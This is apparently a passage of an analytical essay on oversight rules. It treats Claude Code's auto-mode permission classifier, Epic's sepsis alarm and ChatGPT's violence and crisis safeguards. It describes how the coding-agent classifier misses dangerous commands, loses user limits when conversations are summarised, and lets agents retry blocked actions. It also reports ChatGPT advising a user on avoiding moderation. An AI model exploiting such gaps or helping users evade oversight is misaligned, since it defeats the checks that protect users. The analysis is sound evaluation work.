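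In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action. It had not yet measured how many people approved carefully.

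### The experiment with 1,053 testers

A seeded test places a known bad case among real ones to measure how often reviewers catch it. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

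The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to reconstruct the full results:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

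The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. If both had checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. A person who saw only a few prompts might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence that more work per session weakens the check. But part of the fall may have another cause, because Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous command. Testers who approve everything quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group could contain more careless people.

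Even early in a session, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fatigue can't explain most of those approvals, unless other work had already made approving prompts a habit. For people like them, the original rule was a weak check even in short sessions, and the additional prompts in longer sessions made it nearly useless.

### Flagged sessions from real users

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harmful actions that rated at least 7 out of 10 for severity and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Deleting rows from a production database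 is one example of harm in that severity range. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

These sessions involved real work, which the experiment did not, but they are weaker evidence about which check is better. The testers and the classifier in the experiment judged the same commands, whereas users in the real sessions chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer report for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more production-level harm even if manual approval is the better safeguard. Auto mode sessions may also run longer, which would give the agent more opportunities to cause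 harm and make auto mode look worse.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would appear in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the order found among flagged sessions. Anthropic has not published the flagging rates or the number of sessions, and it reports no human check of the model's grades.

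### From an option to the default

Anthropic changed the policy in steps over about seven months:

| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Optional preview for customers on the Team plan |
| 10 July | Optional for all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 28 September | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider |
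| 29 September | Default for some scripted sessions that run without a person present |
| Last week of October | Planned default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the August change took effect as planned. The September dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog*. Users can still choose manual approval, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

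Anthropic also changed its advice on isolation. At the launch in March, it still recommended isolated environments for auto mode. By September, *Choose a permission mode*, a page of the product's documentation, listed isolation as an optional extra layer of protection. Anthropic continued to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

In the experiment, human reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, whereas the March post had assumed a careful reviewer. A classifier that misses 11%, or even 30%, of dangerous commands is far better than the reviewers in the experiment, so it did not have to be perfect to justify this change.

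The October extension has less support, because all the figures in the announcement come from Claude Code. In a general assistant, a dangerous action might be an email to the wrong person rather than a command that deletes files. Vorwerck reports that managers and engineers at Nuro and Garner Health were already cautious about this. An engineer at Nuro reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before it posts them, and the platform manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Under the rules Srivastava proposed for pilots, Anthropic would have to show why the coding results apply to the new environment and users.

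### Would developers do better on their own code?

Anthropic chose the design of the experiment and benefits from the result, because an agent that stops less often gets more use. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Vorwerck, and Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic staff said almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, which suggests that the company trusts the product. That trust does not replace a second experiment by someone with no financial interest in the product.

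The testers also had little to lose, since the project was not theirs, and they presumably wanted to finish the session. Developers who could lose a week of work might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made the task easier. They also worked through a single study session, while a developer may have answered thousands of prompts over several months.

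These differences make 13.6% a poor estimate for any particular company, but they are unlikely to put developers ahead of the classifier. Developers who caught three times as many of the commands as the testers did would catch about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate. The classifier's lead could shrink on harder cases, because it is known to be weak at judging whether a user agreed to a risky action, and clearly dangerous commands probably test that very little. The classifier also stopped most of the deliberate attacks that outside firms tested it with.

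The experiment compared only two policies, a human prompt for each command and an automatic decision for each command. A third option is to let software approve routine actions and ask a person about the rest. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a prototype that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a colleague through Slack. Reviewers would then see a tenth as many requests, and a larger share would deserve attention. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay attention to decisions when they are few and meaningful. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fewer prompts alone may not be enough. It would take a seeded test to find out whether such a system performs better than the classifier.

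### What the classifier depends on

Auto mode is also an oversight policy with its own validity conditions. Several of them depend on session length, which also weakened the original rule.

If a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, the classifier blocks attempts to send code to the shared repository. But it rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations by summarising them. According to the documentation, the summary can omit the instruction, so users who need certainty must write a permanent rule. In October, Anthropic began summarising long conversations that had been idle for about 54 minutes. A user who sets a limit before lunch may therefore find that it no longer applies afterwards.

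The limit of 20 blocks per session doesn't grow with the session either, and users can't change it. At the false-alarm rate from March, an agent taking only harmless actions would reach the limit after about 5,000 of them, or about 14 hours at one action every ten seconds. The prompts would then return, possibly in the middle of the night, and the agent would wait for an answer. The limit is meant to stop an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions, but in this case it would stop an agent only because it had worked for a long time.

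In March, Claude Code ended an unattended session when it reached the limit. By September, it only blocked the action and let the agent continue, so the agent could try again. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 69% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because real attempts resemble each other, but the catch rate for single commands still overstates the protection against an agent that keeps trying.

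The classifier also separates trusted places from external ones. By default, it treats only the working folder and the repositories connected to it at the start as trusted, and everything else as external until someone configures it as trusted. If a company lists a storage area as trusted and later opens it to the public, the classifier may still let the agent put confidential files there. As a company grows, it has more trusted places to keep track of.

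Some actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode suspends broad standing permissions but keeps narrow ones, and Anthropic admits that its list of broad permissions will always be incomplete. For example, one kind of rule for a tool that watches background processes let shell commands run without classifier review until Anthropic fixed this in a later version.

The models behind the agent and the classifier change as well. In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by September it usually ran on Sonnet 5, although Anthropic can substitute another model from its own servers. The agents also gained newer models, including Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A more capable agent may write longer, more complex commands that are harder to judge. Anthropic has also tightened some rules and loosened others. For example, it now blocks deletions whose target the classifier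 cannot determine, but it allows most direct uploads to a project's main branch, which it used to block. The 89% figure therefore describes a classifier, rules and agents that have all since changed.

### Signs that the classifier has become unreliable

A count of blocked actions would be as ambiguous as the users' approval rate. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's session transcripts contained a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block, so Gusto could see the same figure even if its agents had never attempted anything dangerous. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to judge how many should have been blocked.

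The classifier's misses are harder to find, because a spot check of the actions it allowed would probably turn up none, as with the filter that missed 50 bad cases in a million. An organisation can instead look for the damage, by tracing restored files, cancelled passwords and reversed software releases back to the sessions that made them necessary.

Anthropic could repeat the seeded test whenever it changes the classifier, its rules or the agent's model. With 1,053 cases, the margin of error around 89% is about two percentage points, so a fall to 84% would be detectable. The set of 52 real overeager actions is too small for this, since a rise in the miss rate from 17% to 25% would mean only about four more misses. Anthropic should also test actions that the user only partly requested, because the classifier is weakest there, and report results separately for long sessions, unattended sessions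 and the other Claude apps.

User behaviour can give an earlier warning. If false alarms become a nuisance, people will return to bypass mode or write new exceptions, as they did under the old rule. Anthropic already measures how many sessions start in bypass mode, and a rise above 25% would suggest that users were avoiding the new check too.

Organisations that still require manual approval for production systems can run the seeded test on their own reviewers. They would change only the text of a prompt, as in the experiment, so that an approval has no effect, and tell the reviewer afterwards. Even 30 such prompts would distinguish a team that catches nine in ten from one like the paid testers, who would catch about four. Reviewers may become more alert once they know that some prompts are tests, in which case the results will be accurate only while the tests continue.

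## A sepsis alarm in new hospitals and in the pandemic

Hospital staff faced too many alerts years before the users of coding agents did. A well-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it develops because many other illnesses share its signs.

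Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released the model in 2018. Its formula combines about 50 items from a patient's record, such as laboratory results, vital signs and medication orders, into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

The score is meant to be the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis within six hours, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The University of Michigan's hospital set its threshold at 6, and many others used 5 or 6. If the scores are accurate, a hospital that chooses a threshold of 6 is treating a missed case as about 16 times as harmful as a false alarm, so it should expect many false alarms.

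### The Michigan validation of 2021

Researchers at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. With the hospital's threshold of 6, the results were:

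| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all patients but only 33% of those with sepsis (its sensitivity). It left 83% of patients without sepsis unflagged (its specificity). Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis (its positive predictive value), so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

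Many of those patients did not need the alert, because clinicians were already treating them. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

The researchers also measured how well the scores separate patients with and without sepsis across all thresholds. The usual measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation and in other results Epic had reported with health systems.

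### Why Epic's figures were higher

Epic and the Michigan team used different definitions of sepsis. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if their hospital billed for it, and billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

They also differed on when sepsis begins. Epic dated it from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's definition was imprecise and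 not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, though he didn't consider its analysis wrong.

The timing makes a large difference because the model's inputs include medication orders. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, and the order can raise the score. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, a later study there found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time with scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time with data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, when researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

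The gap between 0.83 and 0.63 is therefore poor evidence that the alarm got worse when it moved to Michigan, because it may have been just as weak at the hospitals where Epic tested it. Dutta and colleagues also cite a study that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes at another health system and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

But differences between hospitals did matter. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with far more variation between sites than chance would produce. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

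### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. It told Jercich, for *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model and had picked a low threshold. Epic said that threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one to reduce false alarms. It also argued that flagging the 183 patients was a benefit, because clinicians might otherwise have missed them. Epic answered the complaint that the model was secret by saying that customers could see the full formula.

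The argument about the threshold is only partly convincing. Michigan used a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it could not have reduced the 1,709 missed cases or changed the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

In Epic's own results, raising the alert threshold from 4 to 40 increased the positive predictive value from 16% to 50%, according to CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk*. But higher thresholds also provide less early warning. EHRIntelligence reported on a study in which thresholds of 8 to 10 would have identified only 13 to 20% of patients usefully earlier than clinicians acted. Epic responded in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* that its model had still been the most accurate of the scoring systems compared.

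Epic's best evidence came from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland that randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care or to care with the warning displayed. Epic's Emily Barey told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that patients with sepsis received antibiotics almost an hour sooner with the warning. MetroHealth had first validated the model on its own patients and then organised a team of pharmacists and physicians to respond. This result is compatible with Michigan's, because an alarm that is usually wrong can still help if it comes early and enough people are available to check it.

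### The same alarm where sepsis is rarer

A hospital with fewer cases of sepsis would get less from the same alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 2.2% of MetroHealth's patients had sepsis, about a third of the rate in the Michigan validation. The table applies the sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83% from Michigan to both rates:

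| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 6.6% (Michigan) | Prevalence 2.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 181 | 174 |
| Correct alerts | 22 | 7 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 4% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis found | 8 | 24 |

The number of alerts hardly changes, because nearly all of them are false at either rate. A manager who compared only alerts per patient would think the alarm worked equally well in both hospitals.

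As with the futures detector, error rates can change along with prevalence. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a newer version of the model on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of hospitalisations for patients under 34 and 7.0% for patients over 69. If the model had had the same error rates in both groups, about 77% of alerts for the older patients would have been correct. But 14% were correct, compared with 23% for the younger patients, because the false-alarm rate was 32% in the older group and 0.8% in the younger one.

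Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern in the newer version. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency departments treat everything from sprained ankles to organ failure, so the sickest patients stand out, whereas nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings. A hospital that starts to admit sicker patients may therefore get more false alarms even as sepsis becomes more common.

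### Alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

In the spring of 2020, the mix of patients in hospitals changed within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They used a threshold of 6 throughout, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the data by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

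| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of daily alerts rose by 43%. If the share of patients with an alert had stayed the same, there would have been about 620 alerts a day instead of 1,363.

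That share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and patients who come in for a planned operation are usually less ill than the rest. But cancellations alone cannot increase the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing 3,525 patients would have set off an alert, the others would have produced only 953 a day, or 14% of patients. At least 410 of the daily alerts must therefore have come from sicker patients or from changes in how staff tested and treated them.

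One week after the first case, the number of alerts was still within its range for the previous eight weeks, but the share of patients with an alert was already 10.6%, above its earlier maximum of 9.6%. A hospital that tracked only the total would have noticed the change about a week later than one that tracked the share.

Nurses at Michigan reported more alerts than they could cope with, and in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the alerts as spurious and write that the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be a concept shift, since a fever that had once pointed towards a bacterial infection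 could now come from the coronavirus. Singh, who chaired the committee that switched the alerts off, co-wrote the letter.

The count of alerts cannot confirm this explanation, because Wong, Cao and colleagues did not check how many were correct. Their study, which Singh also worked on, is more cautious than the letter. They point out that more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care, so many of the alerts may have concerned patients in real danger. But even a correct alert may have been of little use, because many hospitals' response procedures were designed for bacterial sepsis.

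The pause was reasonable under either explanation, because the nurses could not respond to all the alerts. It probably also did little harm. In the 2019 validation data, the model flagged about four patients a week who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. If it performed about as well in April 2020, the hospital missed the chance to treat about four patients sooner in each week of the pause.

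### The second version and its local thresholds

Epic began developing a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The company adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when it developed the first model, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

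The new version is clearly better. Dutta and colleagues report that Currey and Tarabichi tested both versions in a safety-net hospital's emergency department in 2025 and found an AUROC of 0.90 for the new one and 0.77 for the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues then compared them on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare alerts fairly, they chose the threshold at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The positive predictive value was 13 to 26% for the new version and 7 to 14% for the old one.

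All four health systems had tuned the new version on their own past patients, but they still needed very different thresholds:

| Health system | Prevalence in the analysis | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | False-alarm rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
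| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. If Emory copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more cases but have more false alarms. If all four wanted to catch 60% of cases, the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation would be too high for Michigan and too low for the other three.

Even 60% overstates what the model catches. The analysis left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

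A hospital can set a local threshold by first running the model silently, recording the scores without showing them to staff. It later establishes which patients had sepsis and counts the missed cases and false alarms at each possible threshold. Dutta and colleagues did this at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the northeastern US. They trained the new version on about 250,000 earlier visits and tested it silently on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024.

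The threshold with the best balance between sensitivity and specificity was 9. At that threshold, the alarm caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of its alerts were correct. It flagged 21% of patients, or about 250 a day across the nine hospitals, about 29 of whom had sepsis. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18, so a hospital system may need several thresholds. No more than half of the alerts were correct at any threshold.

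The results also depended on the definition of sepsis. In the same patients, prevalence was 2.9% under Sepsis-3, 2.0% under the CDC's definition and 1.2% under one based on Medicare's quality measure. The share of correct alerts was 11% under Sepsis-3, but 6% and 7% under the other two. If a hospital tunes its alarm to one definition and reports its quality by another, the alarm may therefore look worse in the official figures.

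Epic's figures for the new version agree much better with hospital measurements than its figures for the first version did. The company reported a positive predictive value of 14 to 20% at a sensitivity of 60%, and Dutta and colleagues measured 20%. They attribute the agreement to local training, although Epic and the hospital also used the same definition this time.

A silent test also prevents the alert from affecting how its accuracy is measured. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. A live alert may prompt these orders, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study, which used live alerts, but they found it reassuring that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched versions.

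### Repeated alerts

Most of these figures count each patient once, but nurses may receive several alerts about the same patient. Tuttle and colleagues calculated results by patient and by hour for the new version without local tuning. Counted by patient, 14.5% of alerts at a threshold of 25 were correct. For the hourly count, they checked every hour whether a patient with a recent alert developed sepsis within the next eight hours. By this count, 4% of alerts were correct, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The AUROC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by hour.

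Hospitals often reduce repeated alerts by muting them for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this but note that it cannot make the alerts more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC further, to 0.53. They say this happens because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, which mutes the alert when they need it.

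Muting may still be worthwhile, since the AUROC doesn't measure how many interruptions muting spares the staff. But a hospital that plans to mute alerts should test the alarm with muting on, because a test without muting may greatly overstate how much warning staff will get.

No study has yet shown that the new version improves patients' survival. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Organisations that switch cannot keep their old threshold. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 flagged 21% of patients, and the once-common threshold of 6 would flag even more.

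## ChatGPT's rules for users in crisis and users who threaten violence

OpenAI has to decide which ChatGPT conversations a person should read, which users to ban and when to contact the police. But it rarely learns which users who write about violence would have hurt someone. A hospital, by contrast, eventually finds out which patients had sepsis and can use that information to adjust its sepsis alarm.

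### From a flagged conversation to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the review process. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, search conversations and account behaviour for signs of violence. Trained staff then read the flagged conversations in context. They can dismiss a case, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

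Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It can therefore ban a user just for breaking a rule, but has to predict what someone will do before referring them to the police.

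A threat reaches the police only if every stage passes it on. If the software flagged 90% of real threats, the first reviewers escalated 80% of those, and the investigators referred 70% of those, the police would learn of about half of the real threats. Better software could not recover the threats that reviewers dismiss.

Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* explains that US and Canadian law allow a company to disclose a user's data in an emergency but do not require it to report a threat. The European Union does require large platforms to promptly inform the authorities of content that suggests a serious threat to life.

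### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to Van Dort. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

On 10 February 2026, the same user, who was 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an education assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and died by suicide.

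O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in the account, which it required for a referral. The software had flagged the right person, and staff had read the conversations and banned her, but the company made no referral.

The people suing OpenAI give a different account. British Columbia alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). No court has tested this claim. If it is true, a better criterion would not be enough, because managers could overrule the reviewers who apply it.

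After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. The company's system for detecting banned users who return had missed her.

### The revised criterion

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its criterion "several months ago" with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Reviewers no longer expect a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, because violence may be imminent even if the user never mentions them. Under the new criterion, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

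Such a change can greatly affect how many people a rule catches. Suppose that half of the people planning an attack mention the target to ChatGPT, 60% mention the weapon and 20% mention the date, independently of each other. A rule that requires all three details would catch 6% of them, while a rule that requires at least one would catch 84%. OpenAI's reviewers may not have applied the old criterion so literally, but any rule that requires several details will miss people who reveal only one.

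The looser rule also covers more harmless users. A novelist may well give a target, a weapon and a date, so the presence or absence of such details is poor evidence of whether a user intends violence. OpenAI has not published how many other banned accounts meet the new criterion, and the criterion can't be judged without that number. OpenAI could easily refer 20 accounts, but the police could not follow up 20,000. Its assurance about the June account is less informative because it already knew what the user had done.

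OpenAI apparently did not apply its revised criterion to users it had already banned. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked for the date of the revision. "Several months" before 26 February almost certainly means before the shooting, yet OpenAI contacted the police about the account only after it. Reviewing old bans would have taken time, and a conversation from June is weak evidence that violence is imminent in December. But those users had already worried the reviewers once, so they were an obvious group to recheck.

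O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would periodically assess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence. She did not say how often, or what result would lead to a change. The promise is sensible, but such assessments would not have changed the June decision, because the automated system had flagged the account.

### How far growth can explain the miss

OpenAI did not blame growth for the missed referral, and the known facts give little reason to. Growth usually makes a review rule fail by leaving reviewers too little time for each case. Here, about a dozen people looked at one account and debated what to do. Staff at a service with a thousand users would have made the same decision if they had applied the same criterion to the same conversations, so the criterion was probably wrong from the start.

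Growth may explain why the fault had not become apparent earlier. Suppose that in any year one user in 100 million discusses an attack with a chatbot and then carries it out. A service with a million users would have one such case a century, while one with 800 million would have eight a year. ChatGPT grew from about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 to about 800 million in October, so OpenAI was applying its criterion to so many users that very rare cases had become likely.

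Growth could also have made the second account harder to find. A system that looks for returning users has to compare new accounts with banned ones, and the number of comparisons is the product of the two counts. With 10,000 banned accounts and a million new ones, the system makes 10 billion comparisons a week. If one in a billion produces a false match, staff have ten to check. If both counts grow tenfold, staff have 1,000. A company that tightens the matching rule to reduce false matches will miss more of the users who have returned.

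This is only a possibility, because OpenAI has not explained how the second account escaped detection. The user may have known how to evade it. Mother Jones found that ChatGPT had advised her on how to avoid the company's moderation systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

### Suicidal users and long conversations

OpenAI treats danger to the user differently from danger to others. It trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the user's feelings, to point to crisis services and not to help with self-harm. In August 2025, the company said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

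Most of the protection therefore depends on what the model writes. In the same August statement, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* also reports. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but give a harmful answer many messages later.

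Longer conversations would be riskier even if the model did not get worse as they continued. If each reply had an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be 1% in a conversation with ten replies and 39% in one with 500. OpenAI's admission means that the chance per reply can also rise as the conversation continues. Testing the model with single questions would not reveal either effect.

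These safeguards therefore work reliably only if conversations stay short enough, and conversations can get longer without OpenAI changing anything or the number of users growing. People only have to start using ChatGPT as a companion instead of asking it occasional questions. Those who talk to it for hours about their despair may also be the ones most at risk. If so, an average over all conversations would overstate how well the safeguards work for the people who need them.

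OpenAI now tests ChatGPT in simulated long conversations about mental health, according to its *Update on mental health-related work*. In April 2026, the company said it had also improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several. These changes address the right weakness, though a simulated user may give up or change the subject sooner than a real one.

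The alerts to parents are a separate safeguard. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found the alerts had not worked as intended.

### From percentages to people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of its weekly users show signs of a crisis. The shares look tiny until one multiplies them by the roughly 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week:

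| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

The groups may overlap, so adding the numbers could count some people more than once. OpenAI also cautioned that small differences in measurement can change such estimates considerably, because the conversations are rare. The software that produces the estimates makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged only 0.05% of users, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million people in the second row.

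The number of users in crisis helps explain why ChatGPT, rather than a person, responds to most of them. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal intent would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 6,700 full-time reviewers who each review for 30 hours. Flagging another 0.01% of users would add 80,000 cases a week and require about 440 more reviewers.

The same arithmetic applies to threats of violence, where OpenAI does rely on human review. It has not published how many users its software flags, so the following figures are invented. Suppose that 800 of the 800 million weekly users are seriously considering an attack, and OpenAI can choose between two thresholds:

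| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats flagged | 640 (80%) | 720 (90%) |
| Other users flagged | 80,000 (0.01%) | 240,000 (0.03%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.8% | 0.3% |
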